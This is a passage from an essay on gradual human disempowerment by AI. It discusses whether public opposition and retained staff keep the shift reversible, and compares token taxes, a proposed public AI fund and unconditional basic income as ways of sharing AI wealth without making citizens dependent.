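Gradual change gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts such as Kulveit's for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. These accounts include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest or new laws. People react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has already done, so opposition could begin long before anyone has lost much influence. The AP-NORC poll suggests that many Americans are already receptive to such opposition.

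*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the money it earns. Hungarians removed Orbán despite his handouts, so benefits may not protect an AI company or ministry that makes serious mistakes. Wunsch and Gessler's experiment also supports the sceptics, since offers of money did not make Hungarians noticeably more willing to let a leader remove judges.

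AI could help people hold the powerful to account. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that if people had wide access to advanced models, they could use AI agents to help them understand complicated decisions, detect manipulation and organise against abuses by companies or governments. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, might use an agent to challenge an automated eviction notice.

Delegating decisions can also be sensible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the rules. If an AI system detects tumours better than doctors do, requiring a doctor to make every decision would lead to more deaths. But someone needs to be able to measure the system's mistakes and withdraw it if it gets worse.

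Whether a government can reverse a decision to replace staff with AI depends partly on how many staff it keeps. Suppose a welfare office needs 200 caseworkers to run without AI, and each experienced caseworker can train three new ones a year. An office that kept 20 would have 80 after one year and 320 after two, while one that kept only two would need four years to reach 200. Keeping some people who can do the work is therefore a form of oversight, even if they seem unnecessary most of the time.

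These arguments are strong for mistakes that people can see. Hungarians knew that food was expensive and hospital queues were long. They would have found it much harder to notice that the government no longer needed their work, or that ministers did not understand the laws they were approving. If AI delivered good services throughout, the complaints that brought down Orbán might never arise.

More time also helps only if people can still act when they decide to. An election can replace ministers in a day, but the new ministers may find that no one remembers how to run the tax office without AI. The AI would then stay in place, just as judges stay after the government that appointed them has gone. Jedlička's objection is still a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly. It offers less reassurance about how the conflict would end, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced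 AI could itself cause serious disruption.

### Taxes, funds and dividends

Several proposals would share the money from AI more widely. They could make people more independent or make their support easier to buy, depending on who controls the payments and who can stop them. The table compares these proposals with the free services that companies already offer.

| Arrangement | Who controls the money or service | Can they stop it for one person? | Can they cut it for everyone? |
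|---|---|---|---|
| Free AI services | The company | Yes, by closing an account | Yes |
| Token tax | The government | It includes no payment to individuals | The government decides how to spend it |
| Public fund that owns shares | A commission under the law | Not if everyone qualifies | Yes, and falling profits could also reduce it |
| Unconditional basic income | The legislature | Not if the rules hold | Yes, by changing the law |

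A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies often charge customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on the price final users pay, so a 10 percent tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would raise ten cents. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due, because the AI company might understate the count. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, which would help countries without large AI companies.

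Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. They compare this danger to the situation in oil states, but they are wrong to say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

A token tax would not by itself give citizens any influence. It would replace some revenue from people's work with revenue from AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this change and warn that a state that hands out AI wealth gains economic leverage over its people. Taxing final users would give people some protection, because the government would collect little if they could not afford AI. But people's independence would depend mainly on how the government spent the money, which the tax does not determine.

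Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund in June 2026. His bill would require the largest American AI companies to give half their shares to the fund. McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that a first dividend of 5 percent would pay everyone in the country about $1,000. The fund would also pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

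A seven-member commission would run the fund, and the government would get votes and board seats in the companies. The bill could face a constitutional challenge over the forced transfer of shares, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). President Trump has also discussed government stakes in AI companies with the industry, but no details were public by July.

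Board seats could give the public a new way to oversee AI. McNeal describes the commission as independent and able to block company decisions that would hurt Americans. But the bill would also give every voter a reason to want AI companies to make money. If a new safety rule lowered the fund's value by a tenth, everyone would lose about 100 dollars a year. Opponents of the rule could cite that specific loss against supporters' warnings of a danger that might never happen. The government would have the same conflict, because it would both regulate the companies and own part of them.

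If the president could replace the commissioners at will, the fund might weaken oversight. Long, staggered terms and a published formula would make the dividend harder to use as a reward, though a government can still fill supposedly independent bodies with its own people, as Hungary's did.

Basic income does more to make people independent. Fehér, a board member of the campaign group Unconditional Basic Income Europe, argues that a payment everyone receives by right would let poor Hungarians say no to mayors who control access to work and firewood. One study he cites found that support for Brazilian parties that trade favours for votes fell when the Bolsa Família programme expanded cash payments to poor families. Those payments had conditions, such as sending children to school, but did not depend on how people voted.

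A Finnish experiment from 2017 to 2019 tested unconditional payments more directly. Recipients' turnout in municipal elections was about three percentage points higher, and six to eight points higher among people who had seldom voted before. This counts against the fear that people who receive money from the state lose interest in politics. But Finland's other institutions were working well and most Finns still helped fund the state through their work and taxes, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if nearly everyone lived on such payments.

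Even if no official can take a dividend away from one person, the government may still be able to cut it for everyone. Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the payments, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full payment. Alaskans could respond to the cut at the polls, and most of them had other income. People who depended on an AI dividend for everything would find such a cut much harder to bear, and without fair elections they would have little chance of reversing it.
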